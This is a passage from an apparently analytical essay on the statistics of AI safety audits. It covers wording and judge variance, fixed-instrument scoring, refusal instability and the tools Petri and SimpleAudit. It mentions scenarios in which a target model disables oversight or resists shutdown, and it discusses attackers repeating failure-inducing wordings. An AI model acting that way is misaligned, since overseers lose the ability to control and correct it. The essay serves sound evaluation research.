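Adding the wording term makes 1,000 scenarios with one sample each, which had looked like by far the best use of the money, do worse than 100 scenarios in five wordings. Even an infinite number of scenarios would leave 3.0 points of error if they all used one wording. Using several wordings means writing them, but it takes no extra conversations.

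(The example is a little artificial, because a wording can't push the failure rate below zero in the 70 scenarios that the model never fails. In practice the shift would fall mostly on the other 30. That adds an interaction, but the formula divides it by $N$ and $V$, so the results barely change.)

All this assumes that the scenarios share a wording, such as common instructions or a template. If somebody phrases each of 1,000 scenarios independently, the shifts differ between scenarios and average out, and the standard error returns to about 1.0. Petri comes closer to independent phrasing, since its auditor model writes new text for every conversation. But an auditor model presumably has habits of style that run through all its conversations, and these are a shared condition too. Petri 2.0's published results cover only two sets of such habits.

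The error in a comparison depends on whether the wording moves both models together. The paired comparison of a 12% model with a 9% model had a standard error of 1.2 points with ten samples per scenario. If each wording shifts both models equally, the standard error stays at 1.2 points. If the shifts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error with one wording is 4.4 points, which is larger than the three-point difference between the models. Using five wordings reduces it to 2.2 points.

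*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about judges. It takes the system under test as the object of measurement and argues that, in a design with systems, items and judges, running more items can't average away the error from a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, even though this is the usual response to noisy evaluations.

A confidence interval that ignores such terms becomes less likely to contain the true value as the number of items grows. Messing simulated evaluations that each used one randomly chosen combination of wording, judge and temperature, and computed the usual 95% interval from the spread between items. The interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000, because it narrowed around the wrong value. Messing made the three effects equal and conspicuous to show the problem clearly, so the percentages are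 illustrative and do not describe any real benchmark.

### What Messing measured

Messing's safety study used AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Four models answered 36 of its prompts, and after Messing dropped three cases, 141 answers remained. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified each answer as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judge's instructions and three temperatures. Each judge repeated every combination of answer, wording and temperature eight times, which produced 50,760 verdicts in total.

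The judges found 94% of the answers safe, and most of the variation came from a small number of borderline cases. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 43.9% of the total variance. The effect of the instructions' wording on a judge's verdict about a particular answer accounted for about 4%, and the general effect of wording was one of several small terms that together made up 1.2%. More capable judges did not agree more. On 24 of the items, disagreement accounted for 60.6% of the variance among three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compared with 23.8% among the original three judges. These shares depend on the statistical model. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the main study's 43.9% becomes 87%.

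Messing varied the judge's instructions and temperature but kept the four models' answers the same. The results therefore measure variation in scoring. The small figures for wording don't show how the models would have answered if the hazardous prompts had been reworded, so they aren't evidence that wording hardly matters in safety audits.

Even for the judges, a small share of the variance can be misleading. Messing projects that doubling the number of answers would cut the variance of the overall safety rate by 38.7%. If all of that variance shrank with more answers, the cut would be 50%, so about 23% of it does not shrink. By Messing's formula, that 23% comes from terms for the wording of the judge's instructions, which were at most 1.2% of the variance of a single verdict. Their share grew because averaging reduced everything else much faster.

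The MMLU study does vary what the target models see. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, so it needs no judge. Three models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and GPT-4o) answered 200 questions in five wordings at three temperatures, eight times each, for 72,000 answers:

| Source | Share of the variance of one answer |
|---|---|
| Questions within a subject category | 43.4% |
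| Question and model | 20.6% |
| Sampling | 19.8% |
| Question and wording | 7.6% |
| Subject category | 6.2% |
| Wording and model | 1.5% |
| Wording | 0.5% |
| Model | 0.5% |

The wording effect is negligible for a single answer, but not for one model's average over all 200 questions, and Messing calls it negligible based only on the 0.5%. If each question is asked once, all in the same wording, averaging divides the question and sampling terms by 200 but leaves the two terms for wording across questions, 2% together, unchanged. Those two terms then make up about 80% of the variance of the average. Including them raises the standard error from about 2.7 points to about 6, which fits Messing's finding that the usual standard error on MMLU is 57% too small.

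That does not settle how wide the error bars should be. The usual intervals contained each model's average over all conditions 93% of the time, as often as Messing's much wider ones, because wording happened to have little effect on two of the three models. A single wording variance for all three is too large for those two and probably too small for the third. An auditor interested in one model should estimate the effect of wording on that model.

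Messing's estimate that standard errors are 40 to 60% too small summarises three studies, with figures of 57% for MMLU, 43% for AILuminate and 41% for ratings of political ideology. Only the MMLU figure concerns target models, and it comes from questions with right answers. The estimate therefore does not establish how strongly wording affects target models more generally.

### Which wordings belong to the universe

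To average over all admissible wordings, an investigator must first decide which wordings are admissible. Generalizability theory leaves this decision to the investigator. Brennan notes that one investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another might want high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but readers have to check whether the chosen set is the one they care about.

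AI researchers differ considerably on which prompt variations count as equivalent. Messing counts wordings as equivalent if they share the task instruction, output format and mode of reasoning and differ only in word choice and sentence structure. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, also include the typing errors and other mistakes that real users make. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, and a prompt that imitates a system with access to reference documents as three samples from one universe of common strategies. By Messing's rule these are different conditions, much like different temperatures, and an average over them describes no particular way of using the model. The same target model could have a different universe score under each of these definitions, and each score would be correct for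 its own universe.

Once an auditor has chosen a universe, the wordings in the audit have to represent it. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) assumed that conditions are a random sample from the universe. This is a much weaker assumption than that of earlier theories, which required all conditions to have equal variances and equal correlations. Even so, wordings are hard to sample randomly because there is no list of phrasings to draw from. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treat essay tasks as random because they consider the tasks representative of a larger universe, but they had only two tasks of each type, far too few to check this.

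Messing assumes that wordings are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that before seeing any results, the auditor has no reason to expect one wording to score higher than another. Messing also requires that no wording be systematically better than the others, which seems too strict, since $\rho_v$ describes exactly such differences. They only need to be unpredictable in advance. A benchmark's published wording often fails this test, because developers may have tuned their models to it. Paraphrases by a language model can fail less obviously, by resembling one another more than they resemble what people would write. Messing's five wordings were an original instruction and a Claude model's rephrasings of it, so Messing regards the estimated wording effects as a lower bound. In Messing's simulations, wordings of very unequal quality distorted the projected error by less than 2%, but this result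 doesn't address the error from using a set of paraphrases that misses most of the universe of wordings.

A handful of wordings also gives only a rough estimate of how much failure rates vary with wording. If five wordings produce failure rates with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 8.6 points, assuming a bell curve. With ten wordings and the same observed standard deviation, it runs from 2.1 to 5.5 points. Messing recommends at least three wordings because three nearly remove the bias in the estimate, but the estimate is still imprecise. Messing reports that with so few wordings, a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value only 80 to 90% of the time unless the analyst corrects for this.

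The hardest problem is telling when a paraphrase has changed the question. Messing gives "Is this post hateful?" and "Does this contain hate speech?" as two wordings of one instruction. But a post that quotes a racist slogan to condemn it contains hate speech without being hateful. A careful judge should answer the two questions differently, and the model would then treat a correct distinction as measurement error.

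Such cases are common in behaviour audits. In the hospital scenario, one version of the memo might say that the administrators "shut down" systems that favour expensive treatments, and another that they "replace" them. If a target model disables the oversight more often after reading "shut down", it may be reacting to a superficial cue. But it may also be reacting to a real difference, since a replaced system might go on running elsewhere, and the scenario is meant to reveal a disposition to resist being shut down. In that case, averaging over the two versions would hide the difference the audit should report.

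The auditor can't use the target model's behaviour to decide which paraphrases are equivalent. Throwing out every wording that gives an unusual result would guarantee a small wording effect, and keeping only wordings that produce failures would be just as bad. It is better to list in advance what a wording may change and what it must preserve, including who is speaking, what information the model has, what it is allowed to do and what is at stake. People who have not seen the results can then check each paraphrase against the list. They will still disagree about some paraphrases, and it is worth reporting the score with and without those.

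Some researchers keep the sample of wordings but doubt that the average is the right summary. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores across a pool of prompt templates. They suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for a user who knows nothing about writing prompts. They run only a small share of the combinations of template and question, and estimate the rest with a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how favourable the template is and how hard the question is. With 100 templates on MMLU, this costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations. An auditor of harmful behaviour would look at the wordings with the highest failure rates. If failure rates across wordings are normally distributed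 with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 3 points, one wording in twenty gives a rate of about 17% or more, which the average alone does not show.

The universe score also depends on how much weight each wording gets. The hospital scenario's score was 30% because its two wordings, with failure rates of 10% and 50%, were equally likely. If nine in ten administrators would use the first wording, the score would be 14%. For ordinary requests, a developer could take the weights from records of what users type. Hardly any such records exist for memos that threaten to shut an AI system down, so the auditor has to make up the weights.

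## The view that every fixed procedure is its own measuring instrument

An auditor who doesn't want to make up weights for different wordings can stop averaging over them. On this view, an audit is one particular procedure, with fixed scenarios, wording, judge and settings, and a score describes how a target model behaves under that procedure. A repetition is another run of the same procedure. If one set of instructions gives a failure rate of 12% and another gives 16%, neither figure is wrong, because each set belongs to a different measuring instrument. The difference of four percentage points is therefore not measurement error. Because the level of a score depends on so many arbitrary choices, an auditor should report only differences between models tested with the same instrument.

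This view is attractive because a fixed procedure can be written down completely. Anyone with the files can rerun a fixed set of wordings, even though nobody can list every admissible wording of a scenario. A fixed procedure also suits the many decisions that are comparative, such as which of two models to buy or whether an update has made a model worse.

Comparing figures from different procedures can be badly misleading. If each attempt to make a model misbehave independently succeeds 2% of the time, an auditor who reports the chance of at least one success will give 2% for one attempt and 87% for a hundred attempts. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations differ in the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and the attacks they consider. They avoided comparing numbers across papers when such differences changed the quantity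 being estimated.

### A true score belongs to its test

The view accepts a consequence of the classical definition of the true score as the expected score on a test. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh work out this consequence for IQ tests in *Validity and Truth* (2017). By Lord and Novick's criterion, a test measures a theoretical attribute, such as intelligence, if the expected test score rises with the attribute. If a psychologist equates intelligence with the true score on a test, the test measures intelligence perfectly, because any quantity rises with itself. The same argument works for every test, however bad. A second IQ test has a different expected score and therefore measures a different intelligence.

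Borsboom and colleagues criticize this as a consequence of operationalism, the doctrine that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, adds that classical test theory fixes the link between attribute and score by definition, so researchers who use it cannot investigate that link. An auditor who defines "tendency to undermine oversight" as the score on 100 scenarios can no longer ask how well those scenarios measure the tendency.

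The alternative is a *latent variable model*, in which an unobserved attribute influences the answers to several questions. Unlike a definition, such a model can be wrong. In the simplest version, the expected score on each question depends only on the attribute and rises with it.

Borsboom has since helped to defend the simple total score. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) point out in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that under a wide range of latent variable models, people with higher totals have more of the attribute on average. So an audit average may well rank models by some disposition if that one disposition drives the answers in all the scenarios, which is an empirical question.

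Someone who holds the fixed-instrument view can claim nothing about the model's disposition. But they then need another reason to care about the score, because a procedure that anyone can repeat may still measure nothing of interest.

### The conditions SimpleAudit attaches to its scores

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, try to supply that reason. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that wants to choose a language model for advising the public and has no Norwegian safety benchmark with agreed correct answers. Their open-source tool, SimpleAudit, can run entirely on the agency's own computers. As in Petri, an auditor model converses with the target model, and a judge then gives the transcript a severity $s_i$, here from 0 (the worst failure) to 4. With $N$ scenarios, the score is

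$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

SimpleAudit also reports the *critical rate*, the share of scenarios with a severity of 0. Four scenarios rated 4, 4, 4 and 0 give the same score as four rated 3, which is 75, but the critical rate is 25% for the first set and 0% for the second.

Gautam and colleagues attach a "claim contract" to the scores. The user must fix the scenarios, the scoring rules, the auditor, the judge, the number of turns, the sampling settings and the number of runs. Changing any of these makes a new instrument, and scores from two instruments can't be compared directly without a separate study to convert one scale to the other. Under a fixed instrument, the user may claim that one model scores higher than another, that the difference is concentrated in certain categories of scenario, that critical rates differ enough to cross a threshold, or that the result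 is sensitive to the judge. The contract rules out claims that a model is safe in general, that it complies with the law, or that the scenarios cover every hazard.

### Checking an instrument without correct answers

Gautam and colleagues require evidence that the scores respond to the target model's behaviour rather than to noise, the auditor or the judge. They leave local experts to decide whether the scenarios capture safety in Norwegian public services.

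The first check uses models that should differ. The researchers compared three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, with versions of the same models that had their refusals removed. The two versions of each model are about equally capable, so any clear difference in score should come from safety behaviour. Each model had ten runs on eight Norwegian scenarios. The researchers measured the probability that a random run of the safe version scores higher than a random run of the altered one, where 0.5 is chance. With a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as both auditor and judge, the probabilities were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00. The lowest probability for any combination of the two larger local models in these roles was 0.89.

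This is an easy test because it compares two extremes. Auditors more often need to compare two ordinary models that both refuse most harmful requests.

For the second check, the researchers varied the target, auditor and judge and fitted a linear model to the scores. They report *partial eta squared* for each factor,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{residual}}},$$

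where the first sum of squares is the variation that the factor accounts for and the second is the variation that no factor accounts for. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to 1.05, which is possible because each has its own denominator. Converting them to shares of a single total gives a more intuitive picture, although only a rough one, because the design did not include every combination of models:

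| Factor | Partial eta squared | Rough share of total variation | Partial eta squared, safe targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 38% | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 14% | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 12% | 0.69 |
| Unexplained | | 36% | |

The target has the largest effect, as the check requires, but this depends partly on which targets the researchers chose. Half of them had their refusals removed. Among the three safe targets alone, the target still has the largest effect, but its confidence interval slightly overlaps the auditor's. Even those three models differ greatly in size, and two rival models of similar quality would produce a smaller target effect with the same instrument.

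The analysis also has no term for scenarios or wording, since every run used the same eight scenarios. On the fixed-instrument view, it doesn't need one, because the scenarios are part of the instrument. But the 0.52 therefore provides no evidence about how much wording affects the results.

### Ten runs compared with themselves

The third check is whether scores stabilize over repeated runs. For safe targets, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run mean by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by only 0.9 points. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs give a score stable to within about one point.

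The 0.9 is too low, because the nine runs are among the ten that they are compared with. Let $M$ be the average of all ten runs and $x$ the score of the run left out. The average of the other nine is $(10M - x)/9$, so its distance from the ten-run average is

$$\left|\frac{10M - x}{9} - M\right| = \frac{|M - x|}{9}.$$

This is always one ninth of the distance for the run left out. The average distance for nine runs must therefore be one ninth of the average distance for one run, and $8.3/9$ is 0.92. An instrument with ten times as much noise would show the same ninefold improvement. (The calculation assumes that no run appears twice in a subset. The reported figures fit this, since drawing with repeats would have left a distance of nearly 3 points.)

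The relevant error is the distance from the true score under this instrument. If a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $k$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ around the true score. Its standard deviation around the ten-run average is only $\sigma\sqrt{1/k - 1/10}$, which reaches zero at ten runs however noisy the instrument is. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average distance of 8.3 points between a single run and the ten-run average implies a $\sigma$ of about 11. The average of ten runs would then typically be about 3 points from the true score rather than 1.

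The paper's appendix describes these as distances for individual scenarios, so an average over many scenarios may be steadier. Gautam and colleagues' comparison for the Norwegian agency allows a more direct calculation. On 36 scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 43.7 and Google's Gemma 3 of the same size scored 37.6. Their scores had standard deviations of 5.0 and 4.9 points across ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. Borealis is very probably ahead on this instrument, but a 95% interval for its lead runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points.

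A single ranking would also have hidden a result the agency needs to know. On the scenarios about language, the same Borealis model did slightly better than Gemma on average, scoring 1.6 points higher, but it failed badly more often, with a critical rate 3.8 points higher.

### What cancels in a difference

The rule of reporting only differences depends on the instrument's errors affecting both models equally. Write the score of target $t$ with auditor $a$ and judge $j$ as

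$$S_{taj} = \mu + T_t + A_a + J_j + (TA)_{ta} + (TJ)_{tj} + \epsilon,$$

where $A_a$ and $J_j$ are the auditor's and judge's effects on all targets alike, and the terms in brackets are their effects on one target in particular. Subtracting the score of target 2 from that of target 1 gives

$$T_1 - T_2 + \big[(TA)_{1a} - (TA)_{2a}\big] + \big[(TJ)_{1j} - (TJ)_{2j}\big] + \text{noise}.$$

Comparing models under the same fixed procedure cancels out any effect that shifts all their scores equally. If a judge takes ten points off every model, the differences between models stay the same, as long as no score hits the bottom of the scale. Bias towards one family of models, which GPT-5 seemed to show as a judge in Petri's first results, does not cancel out.

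Gautam and colleagues argue that reliable judges disagree mostly about overall severity. The two larger local judges often differed from GPT-5 on the exact severity, but usually by one step. They gave a low severity or a pass to about 10% of the cases GPT-5 had rated critical or high. GPT-5 did the same to 4% of those cases when it marked the transcripts again, and the smallest judge did so to 44%. These results support the argument for the larger judges, but the researchers did not measure how much of the judge effect cancels.

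The choice of auditor affects the differences between models' scores as well as the scores themselves. A stronger auditor model puts more pressure on the target, which lowers the scores of safe models but can hardly lower those of models already near the bottom. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safe models' scores nearly vanished. Suppose two models score 80 and 60 with a mild auditor and 15 and 12 with a harsh one. The order is the same, but the difference has shrunk from 20 points to 3. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend using an auditor as capable as the targets and naming it in every report.

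The partial eta squared values do not help distinguish the two cases, because the researchers' linear model contains only the shared effects, $A_a$ and $J_j$, which cancel for both auditors and judges. Anything that does not cancel is left in the unexplained part. The clustering of the safe models' scores is better evidence about the auditor. The evidence about judges is also incomplete, because the targets and all the local judges in the validation runs were Qwen3.5 models. If these judges favour their own family, every target benefited and the runs could not have revealed the bias.

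### The same checks on Petri

Gautam and colleagues also applied their checks to Petri 2.0, using the same scenarios and local models, with ten runs each. They tested whether at least one of the 38 dimensions scored by Petri's judge would pass, and "concerning" did. It separated safe models from altered ones with a probability of at least 0.99 in all twelve combinations of judge, auditor and target size. The target also had the largest effect on the score, although its partial eta squared was only 0.20 when all targets were pooled. That is strangely low for two groups that hardly overlap, and the paper does not explain it.

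The stability check has the same flaw as before. The average distance for "concerning" fell from 0.38 to 0.04 points for safe targets and from 0.62 to 0.07 for altered ones, again to about one ninth of its earlier value in both cases.

The dimensions that failed are more informative, because they show that the checks can reject something:

- *Unprompted bizarre behaviour* depended strongly on the target but did not separate safe models from altered ones. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the probability was 0.39, below chance. The dimension seems to have picked up differences in capability.
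- *Admirable* behaviour depended at least as much on the judge as on the target, with values of 0.26 and 0.20.
- Thirteen dimensions never registered anything, and eight more did so in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Scores like these are perfectly stable across runs and useless for comparing models.

With 38 dimensions, it is easy to find one that passes, and finding one does not validate Petri as a whole. Petri's users choose which dimensions to report and how to combine them. On the fixed-instrument view, each choice creates another instrument, so a team has to settle on one before it compares successive models. Petri's developers built it to discover unexpected behaviour, and the freedom to choose helps with that.

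### A wording that favours one model

Those who average over wordings, following generalizability theory, reply that a fixed wording can favour one model, hiding an error in the measured difference. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time on average over all sensible wordings, but the audit's wording raises the first model's failure rate to 12% and lowers the second's to 9%. The audit then shows a three-point difference, and a buyer whose users word their prompts differently would choose the second model for no good reason.

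Borsboom's work supports this reply. Borsboom argues that group differences in test scores reflect differences in the attribute only if the test works the same way in each group, a condition called *measurement invariance*, and complains that influential studies of group differences in IQ never tested for it. Giving everyone the same test does not guarantee measurement invariance. In the hospital scenario, two target models with the same disposition might respond differently because one was trained on many stories about AI systems resisting shutdown and reacts to the words "shut down".

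Gautam and colleagues themselves report how far a comparison can depend on the instrument. With one fixed judge, they tested Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models on four Norwegian sets of scenarios and three English ones:

| Average score | Norwegian sets | English sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 23 | 68 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 38 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 60 | 84 |
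| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 44 | 22 |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma beats the smallest Qwen by 15 points in Norwegian and loses to it by 44 in English. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen leads Gemma by 16 points in one language and 62 in the other. These results do not isolate the effect of wording, because the Norwegian and English sets also cover different situations. The judge was also a Qwen model, which may account for some of Qwen's lead.

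A defender of fixed instruments would accept all of this and say that the Norwegian and English sets are separate instruments that give different answers, and that the agency should use the Norwegian one. That works when a buyer knows which instrument resembles the intended use. It works less well for wording, because an agency can't know how its users will phrase their requests and has no reason to prefer the scenario author's phrasing.

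The two camps could run the same audit and would still disagree about its error bars. A procedure that puts every scenario in the same five wordings is also a fixed instrument, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But one camp treats the five wordings as fixed, while the other treats them as a small sample.

### When a rewrite makes a new instrument

Taken strictly, the fixed-instrument view implies that correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt creates a new instrument. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, make a more practical distinction. They treat typing errors, extra line breaks and a few changed synonyms as noise that a good instrument should withstand, but they count a prompt with whole sentences rephrased or scoring rules reordered as a new instrument that needs its own check. Their argument concerns the instructions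 given to judges, so applying it to the scenarios that a target model reads is an extrapolation.

They tested seven judge models on texts and images, each with an original prompt and three lightly edited versions. Their statistical model gives each judged item $j$ a latent quality $\theta_j$, which all versions of the prompt share. Each version $p$ has its own sharpness $\alpha_p$ and its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ for awarding at least $k$ points:

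$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

For each version, they calculate how much quality varies among items that received the same rating. They then divide the standard deviation of this figure across versions by its mean and accept a judge if the result is below 0.1. For rating the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o got 0.06 and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.03 for rating the helpfulness of answers and 1.08 for rating their complexity. No judge passed on any criterion when rating images.

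This measure misses changes that shift every rating equally. If a typing error made a judge rate everything one point higher, the result would be zero, because the same items would still share a rating. This is harmless when an auditor reports only differences between ratings, but it matters when an auditor reports the ratings themselves.

Even some of the light edits changed the prompt's meaning. In the prompt for rating answers, "consistent" became "coherent" and "sophisticated" became "complex", although coherence and complexity are two of the qualities the judge has to rate. Some of the instability may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed question.

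The line also conflicts with Messing's rule, which allows prompts with different sentence structures to be equivalent. Choi and colleagues would count many of the same prompts as separate instruments, partly because earlier studies found that such rewrites greatly change models' outputs. That reason is risky, because setting rewrites aside when they have large effects will make wording look harmless.

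## The view that the variation is part of the behaviour

The first three views all use an average and differ in what they average over. On a fourth view, the average leaves out part of what an audit should report, because each user sees a single answer. If a target model refuses to help with a crime nine times in ten, about one in ten users who ask will get help. It is misleading to call this a model that refuses but was measured with noise, because sometimes helping is part of how it behaves.

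Engineers in other fields treat unpredictable behaviour as a defect even when average performance is good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically and aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

For a single scenario in one wording, this view is closer to the first one than it looks. When each answer is either a failure or not, the failure rate $p$ determines the whole distribution, including its variance, $p(1-p)$, so an auditor who reports a rate of 10% leaves out nothing about that distribution. Rounding the 10% down to "refuses" would be a mistake. An average over several scenarios or wordings does lose information, because many different patterns of failure have the same average.

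### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's decision to refuse changes when the request stays the same. Four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, which produced 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

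Part of this comes from mixing temperatures. With five seeds at temperature 1, between 13 and 24% of prompts flipped, and at temperature zero between 5 and 12% did. Part of it comes from using three labels. If partial help counts as refusal, the average flip rate across the models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also adds some. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the judge did not give all five answers the same label.

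The flips also cluster by subject. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers share a label. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of the prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many copyright requests the collection contains.

For Llama, Larsen also checked how often a single answer matches the majority label for its prompt. The two agreed 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature zero (greedy decoding) and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures somewhat overstate the model's consistency, because the single answer is also counted when determining the majority. With five seeds, a model that chose between two labels by tossing a fair coin would still match the majority 69% of the time.

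On the fourth view, it is also odd to treat the majority label as the truth. If a model refuses a prompt 11 times and complies 9 times, the majority label is "refusal", and a single-sample test that draws one of the nine harmful answers is counted as wrong, though those answers are surely the most important thing the test found. Larsen's figures on repeated attempts fit this view better. In about 13% of prompt-model combinations, the model complied fully at least once. For the median case among these, an attacker would need two attempts on average, although that also means the model rarely refused many of these prompts.

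### Repeated attempts on newer models

Larsen's models all have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and larger models could vary less. Recent evidence suggests that they still vary a good deal. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 ordinary office tasks, each with an opportunity to cause harm. In one, a manager asks the model to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the model should keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each model attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 for 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro for 9.1%.

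The last two models swap ranks if one safe attempt per task is enough. DeepSeek managed at least one on 51.8% of the tasks and Gemini on 46.4%. DeepSeek was sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe on 43% of the tasks, compared with 23% for Gemini. Either model could be the one that acts unsafely more often, because DeepSeek's average rate of safe attempts could be anywhere from 18 to 43%, and Gemini's from 28 to 42%. The tasks are also unusually hard, since Li and colleagues selected ones that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. That probably raises the share with mixed results.

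When a benchmark reports the average along with both extremes, a reader can recover how much of the variation comes from sampling. *HealthCraft* (2026), a set of simulated tasks in emergency medicine, gives these results for three trials per task:

| | Average | At least one success | Three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.8% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 24.6% | 3.1% |

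Let $p$ be a model's chance of success on a task. The three columns estimate the averages of $p$, of $1-(1-p)^3$ and of $p^3$ over the tasks. Since

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 3p - 3p^2 + p^3,$$

the average of $p^2$ for Claude is $(3 \times 0.248 + 0.138 - 0.379)/3$, or 0.168. The prediction variance, the average of $p - p^2$, is then 0.080 out of a total of 0.186. Sampling accounts for about 43% of the variation in Claude's results and, by the same calculation, 65% of the variation in GPT-5.4's. Claude's success depended more on which task it got, and GPT-5.4's more on luck.

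### Two ways to fail 1% of the time

The distinction matters most for rare failures. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time on average. The first fails at random, with a 1% chance under any wording. The second always fails under 1% of wordings and never under the others. If someone picks a wording at random and uses it 100 times, the first model fails at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The second has a 1% chance of failing, because it fails only if the chosen wording is one of the bad ones. If they instead pick a new wording at random for each use, both models have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

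The expected number of failures is one in every case. If 1,000 hospitals each write their own standard wording and use it 100 times, either model will produce about 1,000 failures. With the first model, roughly 630 hospitals will have at least one failure. With the second, about ten hospitals will have a failure every time, and the other 990 will have none.

Which model is worse depends on the harm. If a single failure can kill someone, the first model is worse because it exposes far more hospitals to that risk. If staff can catch and correct an occasional failure, the first model is tolerable and the second ruins ten hospitals' work. The second is easier to repair, though, because a developer can look for what the bad wordings have in common. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from the same group as Rabanser and colleagues, argues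 that, for agents of equal accuracy, developers can target fixes when failures occur on a fixed set of tasks but not when they move around between runs. An attacker would also prefer the second model, since one bad wording works every time.

An audit can miss the difference. If it takes 100 samples of one wording, it will find no failures in the second model 99% of the time. If it takes one sample of each of 100 wordings, the two models will look the same. The remedy that needs the fewest samples is to spread them over many wordings and repeat any wording that produces a failure. The second model will almost certainly fail again, while the first is very unlikely to.

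The same ambiguity affects overall rates across scenarios. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on eleven tasks in which a robot would cause harm by following an innocent instruction, such as putting a knife away in a child's toy box. Each model did each task ten times in each of six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm, and the ten attempts differed only in sampling. Fable 5.2 acted unsafely in between 11 and 31% of attempts, depending on the setting. A rate of 31% could mean that it acts unsafely about a third of the time on every task, or every time on three or four of them. Alt treats the task, not the attempt, as the unit of replication, which avoids the clustering mistake that Lin warned about.

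### Putting a number on consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for the reliability of agents, under the headings of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their submission to NIST in March 2026 drew on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and the published version covers 15 models. The models did customer service tasks and general assistant tasks five times each. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successes on task $t$, the consistency of outcomes is the average over all tasks of

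$$1 - 4\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly.

An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the value should be 0, but its expected value with $K$ runs is $1/K$, or 0.2 for five runs. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so the figures may not hold at the settings users have.

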